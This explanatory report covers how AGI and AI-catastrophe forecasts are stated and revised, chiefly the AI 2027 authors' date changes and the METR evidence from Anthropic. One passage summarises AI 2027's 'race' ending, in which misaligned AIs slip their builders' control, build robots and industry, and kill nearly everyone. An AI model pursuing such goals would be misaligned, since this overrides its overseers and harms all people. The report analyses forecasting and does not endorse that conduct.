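# Publicly Revising Forecasts of AGI and AI Catastrophe

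## What does a forecast of AGI or AI catastrophe say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish dates for its arrival, though nobody has a settled method for predicting it. Some also publish odds that it will end in catastrophe, including human extinction. They often revise these numbers, sometimes within months, and readers then have to work out whether the forecaster changed their mind, fixed a mistake, or described the same belief differently.

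The best-known case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a report published in April 2025. It tells a detailed story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and, within about a year, improve themselves into superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it engaging. Alexander's launch announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained there that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while the team was writing, and that other authors' medians were later still. In November 2025 the team added a note to the report's front page saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

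The report was named after a year, but none of its authors gave the event more than a 50% chance of happening by the end of that year. Some readers found this odd, or worse. Whether or not the title was a good choice, the position is coherent, and basic probability shows why.

### Modes and medians

In this field, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date of a stated milestone, with some probability on 2027, some on 2028, and so on. The modal year is the year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which the person gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving.

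In a symmetric, single-peaked distribution the two coincide. AGI timelines are almost never symmetric, because AGI can't arrive before today but there is no latest date by which it must arrive. Money or chips could run short, or current methods could lack something that nobody has identified. The philosopher Toby Ord gives several such reasons for delay in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). AI systems keep saturating benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. Human-written training data is limited. The big recent gains came in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for most work. Each of these could add years. The distribution is therefore right-skewed, with probability concentrated in the near future and a long tail of later dates.

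Here is an invented example. Suppose that at the start of 2025 a forecaster believes the following:

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in it | Chance that AGI has arrived by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4% | 4% |
| 2026 | 11% | 15% |
| 2027 | 16% | 31% |
| 2028 | 12% | 43% |
| 2029 | 9% | 52% |
| 2030 | 7% | 59% |
| 2031–2035 | 18% | 77% |
| 2036–2050 | 13% | 90% |
| After 2050, or never | 10% | – |

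The modal year is 2027, since no other single year reaches 16%. The median falls late in 2029, when the running total passes 50%. This person can truthfully say that 2027 is the likeliest year, that the odds reach even in 2029, and that there is a 69% chance of 2027 ending without AGI. A journalist who prints the mode in April and the median in December will report a two-year delay, although the forecaster has not changed a single number. In January 2026 the AI 2027 team complained of a closely related mix-up in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*: several newspapers had set their old modal year against newer figures of a different kind. (The authors conceded that the comparison was "tricky", because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode prominently.)

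Forecasts of when AGI will arrive span a wider range of years than most people expect. *Broad Timelines*, Ord's essay for Forethought, describes a distribution that Kokotajlo published. It peaks in 2028 but gives AGI only a 27% chance of arriving by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thinks no single number can sum up such a distribution. If a forecaster says "four years", nearly everyone hears "between three and five". Academics may hope that people take a named year as a median, but Ord suspects most people take it as the date from which they can complain that nothing has happened.

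Ord's preferred summary is "we don't know", which Ord admits undersells the information in the curve. It probably undersells it by a lot, since a 27% chance within a couple of years is a strong claim that many people would reject. But when the credible range covers more than twenty years, moving the median by one year is a modest change of opinion, even if it gets the same headline as a large one.

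### The story, the model and the forecaster's own view

A scenario is one detailed story of how events could go. The detail makes the story less likely to come true, but more useful to anyone who wants to argue with it. Eli Lifland, another AI 2027 author, discussed this tradeoff in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). The team made itself write down, for instance, exactly what goals the AIs end up with, though it gave that guess perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right.

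A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step can still be unlikely as a whole. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening. In any given month, it probably won't happen. But over two years the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so a scenario with none is more likely wrong than right. Lifland suspects that AI 2027 had too few such events.

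Still, Lifland said the team tried to write what it thought most likely on the big points, including timing. The year in the title matched Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. The team kept it when his median moved, partly because 2027 was still the mode and partly because redating the whole story would have been a lot of work. Alexander suggested reading the result as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events had roughly a one-in-five chance of going that fast or faster. The front page introduced the story as the team's "best guess" and, further down, as "one of many possible futures". Both descriptions are defensible, and it would be understandable if a reader remembered only the first.

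A model is a calculation that turns assumptions into dates, for example by extending the trend in how long a coding task AI systems can complete. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) presented two models alongside the scenario. With Lifland's inputs, the models gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for AI that outdoes the best human programmers. Lifland's all-things-considered forecast, which adjusted for whatever the models might have missed or got wrong, was 2030. All three figures appeared in one summary table, and a reader could fairly attribute any of them to Lifland.

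The adjustment can go in different directions for different events. By January 2026 the group had a new model, and Lifland's own median was about a year and a half later than the model's for the automation of coding, but a year and a half earlier for AGI. Lifland's AGI median was earlier because the model left out AI's effects on hardware research and the wider economy, which Lifland expected to speed things up.

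People also confuse the median forecast with the date a model produces when every input is set to its own median. Suppose AGI requires two separate advances, each with an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2028. If both are set to their medians, the model gives 2028. But the chance that both have arrived by then is only 25%, so the true median is later. The AI Futures Project reports the two figures in separate columns because they can differ significantly.

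### Which event?

Every date belongs to a milestone, and forecasters do not share a list of them. The AI Futures Project, the group that produced AI 2027, uses a ladder:

- Automated Coder (AC): an AI for which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, define it.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. This takes more than coding. The AIs also need what the group calls research taste, the knack of choosing and interpreting experiments.
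- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes explicit.
- Superintelligence: in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, again at virtually all cognitive tasks.

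In 2025 the lowest milestone was instead the superhuman coder. It required a company to be able to run, on 5% of its computing budget, thirty times as many AI agents as it had research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. Automated Coder is somewhat easier to reach, so the change in definition would by itself make the date forecast for it in 2026 earlier than the date forecast for the superhuman coder in 2025.

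The date in a forecast depends heavily on how the event is defined. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the December 2025 model post cites, the median for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Ord's median is 2038 for "transformative AI", meaning systems that could take over the world if they wanted to and that have at least doubled the pace of science and technology. Kokotajlo's 2030 is for a lesser event, so the gap between the two dates is not entirely a disagreement about the speed of progress. The boundaries are also unclear. Ord compares AGI to a cloud that hikers climb into. It has a clear edge from the valley, but up close there is only thickening mist, and the hikers can argue for an hour about whether they are inside.

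The same forecaster can also give different dates for different milestones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Saying that they are "back to 2027" is therefore accurate for the automation of AI research, but they give AGI only about even odds of arriving by then. Their main new evidence was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026) objected in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that such a report is evidence only about AI research. Many people with long timelines already accept that AI could automate AI research. They doubt that AI would then quickly master other fields, because that may require data that nobody can collect quickly, and METR did not study this.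 If Tadepalli is right, a forecaster could bring the SAR date forward by years and have no reason to change the AGI date.

### Arrival and catastrophe

A forecast that AGI will arrive doesn't imply a forecast of catastrophe. AI 2027 has two endings, and superintelligence arrives at nearly the same time in both. In the "race" ending, the AIs are misaligned, meaning their goals conflict with those of the people who built them. They reach superintelligence around the end of 2027, spend the next two years building up robots and industry until they can survive without people, and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the leading company pauses briefly and switches to a safer design, and its superintelligent AIs turn out to be aligned.

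*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six periods that people conflate under the word "timelines": the time until an AI has some capability, until it affects the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, until AI runs AI research with people out of the loop, until AIs are visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead. Mowshowitz gives these events different odds, putting the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and judging it realistic but unlikely that humanity would lose control of its future that year.

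The chance of catastrophe by a given year depends on both the arrival date and the danger. Take the forecaster from the table, and suppose this person gives AGI a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe, always three years after it arrives. Then:

P(catastrophe by end of 2033) = P(AGI by end of 2030) × P(catastrophe, given AGI) = 0.59 × 0.20 ≈ 12%

If the forecaster now expects AGI later and gives it a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, the chance of catastrophe by 2033 drops to 8%, even though AGI is as dangerous as before whenever it comes. If the forecaster instead keeps the dates and halves the danger, perhaps because of good news from safety research, the chance drops to about 6%. The odds of catastrophe that people quote in conversation, known as "p(doom)", are often closer to the 20% than to the 12%, and people don't always say which they mean.

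In practice, many forecasters link the two factors. Ord notes that AGI in the next few years would come when the world is least prepared, and the November 2026 update argued that companies were not on track to align a SAR arriving in 2027. For these forecasters, an earlier date raises both factors. But the link is a separate belief, and someone can accept the same dates without it.

### Forecasts with conditions

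Many forecasts of when AGI will arrive are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic stated at the top of the page that theirs assumed no large-scale catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or by the companies themselves, and no major disruption of supply chains. The November 2026 forecast includes the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If a condition like these fails, the forecast no longer applies, but that doesn't make it wrong.

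The condition can change the probability considerably. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down and a 10% chance if somebody does, and thinks a slowdown is 25% likely. The overall chance is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.10, or 47.5%, so dropping the condition takes the milestone from more likely than not to slightly less likely than not. Ord says one of the most common errors in the field is forecasting what "could" happen instead of what "will" happen.

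Forecasters also lose track of what their forecasts assume. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it had not been very clear about whether its dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns. Its supplementary materials implied that they did, but in practice the forecasters had not thought about it much, and some had been assuming the opposite. The update said that the project's dates would from then on describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Readers therefore can't be sure that the dates published before and after the update are forecasts of the same thing.

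Conditions matter most when the forecast is also a warning. The November 2026 update that put a SAR in 2027 also called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments followed this advice, there would probably be no SAR in 2027, and anyone who remembered only the date would count the forecast as wrong. The same problem arises in epidemics when people hear a frightening projection and stay at home, so the projected deaths do not occur.

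A forecaster could abuse this by claiming after every miss that people had heeded the warning. That claim can be partly checked, because treaties, laws and announced pauses are public. If 2027 passes with no SAR and none of these, the condition held and the forecast failed. Partial responses are harder to judge. If a company delays one model by four months over a safety problem, or a town votes down a data centre, people can still argue afterwards about whether that was "substantial".

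## How did the AI 2027 authors change their dates?

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote AI 2027. Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. According to Astral Codex Ten, he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel after breaking with OpenAI in mid-2024. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting contest. Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Dean was finishing a computer science degree at Harvard. The story follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from the unreliable AI agents of mid-2025, through the automation of coding in early 2026, to the two endings. Kokotajlo and his colleagues ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from over 100 people, and described their goal as "predictive accuracy".

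### The record

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts for AGI. The table combines that history with their 2026 updates. In forecasts from 2025 on, AGI means TED-AI. AC stands for Automated Coder, and SAR stands for Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
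| 2018 | AGI | 2070 (inferred) | – |
| Early 2020 | AGI | 2050 (inferred) | – |
| November 2020 | "Point of no return" | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | AGI | 2029 | 2060 (for "transformative AI") |
| Early 2022 | AGI | 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | AGI | – | 2050 |
| December 2022 | AGI | 2027 | – |
| November 2023 | 99% of fully remote jobs automatable | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | AGI | – | 2035 |
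| December 2024 | AGI | – | 2032 |
| January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | – |
| February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July 2025 | AGI | – | 2033 |
| August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | – |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | About 1.5 years earlier than in January | About 1.5 years earlier than in January |
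| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | – |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |
| November 2026 | AGI | No date; 35–65% before 2028 | No date; 35–65% before 2028 |

The oldest entries are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-machine parity a 30% chance by 2040 on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the team guesses that as a median this "maybe means something like 2070". By early 2020 he had raised the 30% to 40%, which they read as about 2050. The November 2020 entry is for a different event, a "point of no return", which need not coincide with AGI. The apparent twenty-year drop during 2020 therefore combines a change in his views with a change of event, and it's unclear how much each contributed.

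The reasons are also only partly known. In July 2022 Lifland moved the median to 2050 after "badly underestimating" progress on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge. But Lifland no longer remembers exactly why it later fell to 2038 and then to 2035. The drop to 2038 was probably due in part to faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and the drop to 2035 came at least partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Other people's opinions are some evidence, but their influence is hard to distinguish from social pressure.

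Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025, so his expected wait shrank by about two years, unlike that of forecasters who always put AGI five years away.

### From 2027 to 2030, and from 2031 to 2035

Kokotajlo first moved his date later in February 2025, two months before AI 2027 came out. He gave many reasons, mainly the "benchmarks and gaps" argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. The argument estimates when AI will reach the top of RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering tasks, then adds time for each gap between doing well on such a test and doing the real job, where projects are longer and messier and feedback is slower. Kokotajlo added that he was probably convinced because events "like the pretraining slowdown" had already shaped his intuitions.

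The same work moved Lifland's forecast the other way, toward earlier dates. Early versions of the models gave shorter timelines than he expected, and AI systems were scoring higher on RE-Bench than he would have guessed. The gap between the two medians shrank from eight years in mid-2024 to three years by publication, when they were 2028 and 2031.

Kokotajlo and Lifland then both moved their forecasts later. In July 2025 Lifland changed his to 2033. He cited corrections to the timelines model, in which an outside critic had found errors, and "downlift", meaning evidence that AI tools were making experienced programmers slower. In August Kokotajlo changed his to the end of 2029 after a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. By November he was saying "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", because events were running somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland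 moved his forecast to 2035 that month, based on early results from a new model.

The group released that model, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. The first of its three stages forecasts when the Automated Coder will arrive, using METR's measurements of time horizon. An AI's time horizon is the length of coding task, in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The simplest forecast extends the trend in time horizons until it reaches whatever length seems enough for an Automated Coder. The model then allows for the trend to slow if growth in chips, money and staff slows, and to speed up if AI accelerates AI research. It also allows for the time horizon to grow faster than exponentially even without such help, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon.

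The second stage runs from the AC to the SAR and depends mostly on research taste. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers, and progress depends on whether the AIs' taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. The model runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. In some, AI goes from SAR to superintelligence within months, while in others progress stalls until more computing power is available.

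With every input at its median, the new model gave 2032 for full coding automation, compared with 2027 or 2028 in the old models. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the difference to the new model's assumption that AI would speed up AI research less in the years before coding is fully automated. It also said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

Kokotajlo was uneasy about the result because he still felt that "we just aren't more than 5 years away" from an AC, given how far AI had come in the previous five. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and mostly deferred to the model. Lifland moved the model's AC median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made the same kind of adjustment to the old model and was glad he had. The resulting 80% interval ran from mid-2027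 to 2085.

### The turn in April 2026

The April 2026 update had the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In three months both AC medians had moved earlier by more than a year. The AI Futures Project listed four reasons:

1. The team switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements.
2. It added results for new models: Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
3. Both forecasters shortened their estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double. It had been 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now put it at 4 and Lifland at 4.5.
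4. Kokotajlo lowered the bar for an AC. He had thought it would need to complete three-year tasks 80% of the time. Opus 4.6 impressed him enough to cut this to one-year tasks.

Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 saves six weeks per doubling, or fifteen months over ten doublings. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes log₂3, or about 1.6, doublings, which saves roughly another six months. These figures are rough and don't add up exactly to Kokotajlo's shift, because the doubling time isn't constant in the full model. The first three reasons rest on measurements, but the fourth is a judgment about how good an AI must be before a company would give up its programmers for it, which nobody can measure yet.

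The team also mentioned the commercial success of coding agents, and researchers at AI companies who still predicted automated AI research sooner than the team did, though it gave the researchers' claims little weight. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) supported the same change. It had estimated that progress was at about 65% of the original scenario's pace, which implied an AC in 2028.

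Two weeks later an outside analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), supported the premise that AI progress had sped up. It fitted several curves to the history of four capability metrics and checked which curve best predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But faster progress doesn't by itself show that AI was causing it.

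### New methods in August

By August the group wanted to rely less on time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and small disagreements about the shape of the curve produce very different dates. The group preferred to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

The simple version of this method takes three numbers. Kokotajlo's estimates were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the AC milestone, and 5 months for the quantity (uplift − 1) to double. That quantity therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

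log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028, counting from August 2026. The full model gives an earlier date because the doubling time shrinks as AI does more of the work. A third method extrapolated revenue using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and the authors guessed how much revenue a company with an AC would have.

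All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a bit more confident. He put the AC median at November 2027, with an 80% interval from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, with an interval from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, in his first published forecast of this kind, gave January 2029. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* called the overall change slight, although Kokotajlo's date had moved more than half a year earlier. Some of that shift could come from the update's new assumption that only technical limits slow development.

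The agreement between the three methods may be weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs to all of them. The AI Futures Project conceded that its forecasters might have been "subconsciously biased" towards their existing views, though they mostly tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland, however, looked at the simple uplift model's results first.

The uplift figures rely heavily on Anthropic staff's own estimates. Their reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which, taken literally, means that (uplift − 1) doubled every two months. Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time allowed for an unusually strong model at the end of that period and for colleagues who thought the true pace was slower. A constant exaggeration wouldn't necessarily ruin the trend, but a growing one would. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and judged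 that it gave little evidence about overall risk. METR criticised the sample size, the framing and the coarse questions, and noted that its own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's report on Anthropic came out on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff had worked at the company for eleven weeks, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people would. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

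They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main published measurement was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

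*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident the pattern didn't come from a faster-growing supply of training chips, which could also have produced it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic explained that the material could help other AI developers. METR added that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The redacted material includes the reasons for the 80% guess, and that guess matters a great deal for what the AI 2027 authors did next.

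### What a 1.7-fold acceleration means

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues announced that its estimates implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Two simple ways of separating AI's share from the total give nearly the same answer. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, the increase is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, so AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. If the contributions multiply instead, starting from METR's rounder figure of 2 gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74.

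The result means that AI's help, not counting the other causes of acceleration, now lets Anthropic make about as much progress in one year as it used to make in 1.7 years. In the AI 2027 story, this much help from AI arrives about five months later, in spring 2027.

It does not mean that AI makes each researcher 1.7 times as productive. The effect on researchers has to be much larger, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.) The argument starts from a doubling of overall progress:

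1. AI capability grows through more training compute and through better algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve by more than twice as fast to double the total. If each source normally supplies half the growth, algorithms have to improve three times as fast, since the average of 1 and 3 is 2. Cotra allows for a range of 2 to 3.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Suppose the two matter equally, so that output is proportional to √(labour × compute). With compute fixed, tripling the output takes nine times the labour. Cotra's range becomes 4 to 9.
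3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, so the speedup has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's guess is that researchers need to be about ten times as fast.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a figure of about twelve. Its agreement with the tenfold estimate is encouraging, but that estimate rests on a chain of rough assumptions, and Cotra calls it very uncertain. The staff figure also comes from self-reports like those METR had warned about.

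The authors had not expected so large an acceleration so soon. Less than three months earlier, an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance in Kokotajlo's model distribution, the most aggressive in the group. The new evidence also challenged the reasoning behind the group's December 2025 revision. The group had moved its dates back largely because it had come to expect less help from AI before full automation, but METR was now estimating that the help was already large.

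### How the calculations reach 2027

Lifland and colleagues tried several simple models, then a modified version of their main one.

| Method | How it works | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
| Automation levels | Extends Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
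| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growth in how much extra speedup each capability point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Reported labour uplift | Extends self-reported speedups exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumes AI can keep improving itself through software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Keeps only simulations that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

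The first row is perhaps the most important because it gives 2027 without runaway feedback, assuming only that the current, faster pace continues. The fourth row is the exception, where the authors think an exponential may be too cautious, but they also note that the self-reports may be too optimistic.

These methods overlap a lot. Most use Anthropic's own figures, and the first depends on the same recent speedup that METR measured. If Anthropic's benchmark scores overstate its progress, or its staff overrate their tools, several rows would be wrong at once.

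For the filtered model, the team instead left the AI Futures Model and its inputs unchanged and discarded every simulated future that didn't match the acceleration implied by METR's report. In Kokotajlo's version, fewer than one simulation in 25 had reached an acceleration of 1.7 by November 2026. In the typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste had already matched that of a median human researcher by September, so a SAR was not far off. After the team allowed for further speedup from automation, the median was February 2027, only three months after the forecast.

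Some outside evidence supported the idea that AI's taste was that good. In August, Halstead had cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

The team then added a second filter, keeping only futures in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026. This made the dates later, because in most of the futures that passed the first filter, the speedup had risen even more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months.

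Filtering is a natural way to use surprising evidence, but it relies on the unusual runs of a model that has just predicted badly. If the model's structure is wrong, the few runs that matched November may have done so for the wrong reasons, which would make them a poor guide to February. The authors looked for the fault in both the inputs and the structure but could not reach strong conclusions.

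### What the authors were and weren't sure of

All things considered, the authors thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much, but none of them simply adopted February. Kokotajlo's date moved about a year earlier, since in August he had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's moved more than two years earlier in twelve weeks, since the August median for the AC alone, a lower milestone, had been January 2030. The authors were less sure about AGI, hence the range of 35–65%.

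The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors and asked readers to point them out, though they thought errors were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions. The new dates are also uncertain because they rely on METR's estimates, which the authors qualified with "if they're right". Applying the same 80% share to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI-driven acceleration of about 1.2 to 2.5.

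One of METR's checks suggests the low end is closer. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If 1.4 is more accurate and AI still accounts for 80% of the extra acceleration, the AI-driven figure is about 1.3. That is only slightly above the 1.2 the authors used for May, so it would have been a much smaller surprise.

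METR saw no clear bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treated this as one of the central conclusions of METR's report (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). This conclusion matters nearly as much to a 2027 forecast as the speedup, since the straight-line calculation fails if the new pace lasts only a few months. But Lorica points out that much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. A SAR also has to choose research directions, and it can take months to find out whether a choice was good.

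## Who else moved their forecasts, and how openly?

METR's report on Anthropic also changed minds outside the AI 2027 team. In November 2026, several well-known commentators published earlier dates for AGI or higher odds of catastrophe, about a year after many people in the field had revised their forecasts in the opposite direction. Some told readers more about the change than others did.

A forecaster can state the old view, the new view and the reason for the change, or just start giving a different number and leave readers to notice. A forecaster can also keep the same date but change the event it refers to, by redefining the term or switching to another one. This can be done openly too. The AI Futures Project, for example, replaced its superhuman coder with the Automated Coder and published both definitions.

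Open revisions are easier to find than silent ones, so any list of revisions probably overrepresents the open ones. To show that a forecaster revised silently, someone has to find two dated statements about the same event and establish that the forecaster never acknowledged the change.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The forecasting site Metaculus asks its users when the first general AI system will be devised, tested and publicly announced. At the start of 2025 their collective forecast was July 2031. By January 2026 it was November 2033, according to the careers charity 80,000 Hours. Allowing for the year that had passed, the expected wait grew by sixteen months, to just under eight years. The January figure predates nearly all the news that shortened other people's timelines in 2026.

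A crowd revises its forecasts publicly but doesn't give reasons. Podcast host Rob Wiblin tried to supply some. In his account, the main disappointment of 2025 was how poorly reasoning models generalised. Developers train these models by having them attempt problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and coding, and reinforcing what they did when they succeeded. Many in the industry had hoped the skill would carry over to messier work, such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't, and the models still couldn't do that reliably even after they became much better at mathematics.

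The other worry was how much computing power the improvement required. Wiblin, drawing on Toby Ord's analyses, said that more than two-thirds of it came from giving models longer to think about each question. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world didn't have enough chips to go from one minute to a hundred. The training was also inefficient, because a model might write hundreds of pages and learn from them only whether its final answer was right. Ord estimated that this kind of training might be a millionth as efficient as the older method of predicting the next word. If this was correct, the jump in ability in 2024 and 2025 would be hard to repeat.

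Wiblin later called this explanation perhaps the "worst-timed thing I've ever published", because coding agents had started to work while he was finishing it. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, which he recorded in July, traced the turn to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which impressed tens of thousands of programmers in December 2025. One of them was Andrej Karpathy, who in October had called AI agents slop and said they needed another decade. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. He was frank about changing his mind on the tools, but his remark didn't include a new date to replace the decade.

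Wiblin's own revision was more complete. In January, full automation of AI research would have shocked him in 2027, seemed imaginable in 2028 and begun to look plausible in 2029 or 2030. In July, it would have shocked him in 2026, seemed imaginable in 2027 and seemed plausible in 2028 if current trends continued. He said his AGI timelines had shortened by about a year overall. He also listed what had and hadn't changed his forecast. One thing that had was the arrival of useful agents about a year sooner than he would have guessed.

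Wiblin also said he needed to "partially or significantly walk back" his claim about cost. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had analysed METR's coding tasks and found that as AI systems took on longer tasks, their cost stayed at around 3% of what a human would charge. The models were thinking for longer mainly because people were giving them bigger jobs. Wiblin noted that this was one analysis of one benchmark.

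The worry about messy work remained. Wiblin described a café in Stockholm where an AI manager had hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but had also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Wiblin would see a profit at a shop like this as strong evidence that AGI was close. He wouldn't say the same of superhuman mathematics, because he already expected AI to achieve it, and in July he was a little surprised that AI hadn't made more progress in the field.

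### The revisions of November 2026

By October, AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem and hundreds of other open problems in mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel, another podcaster, gave this a lot of weight. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and the best experts in every field by 2030, plausibly in 2027.

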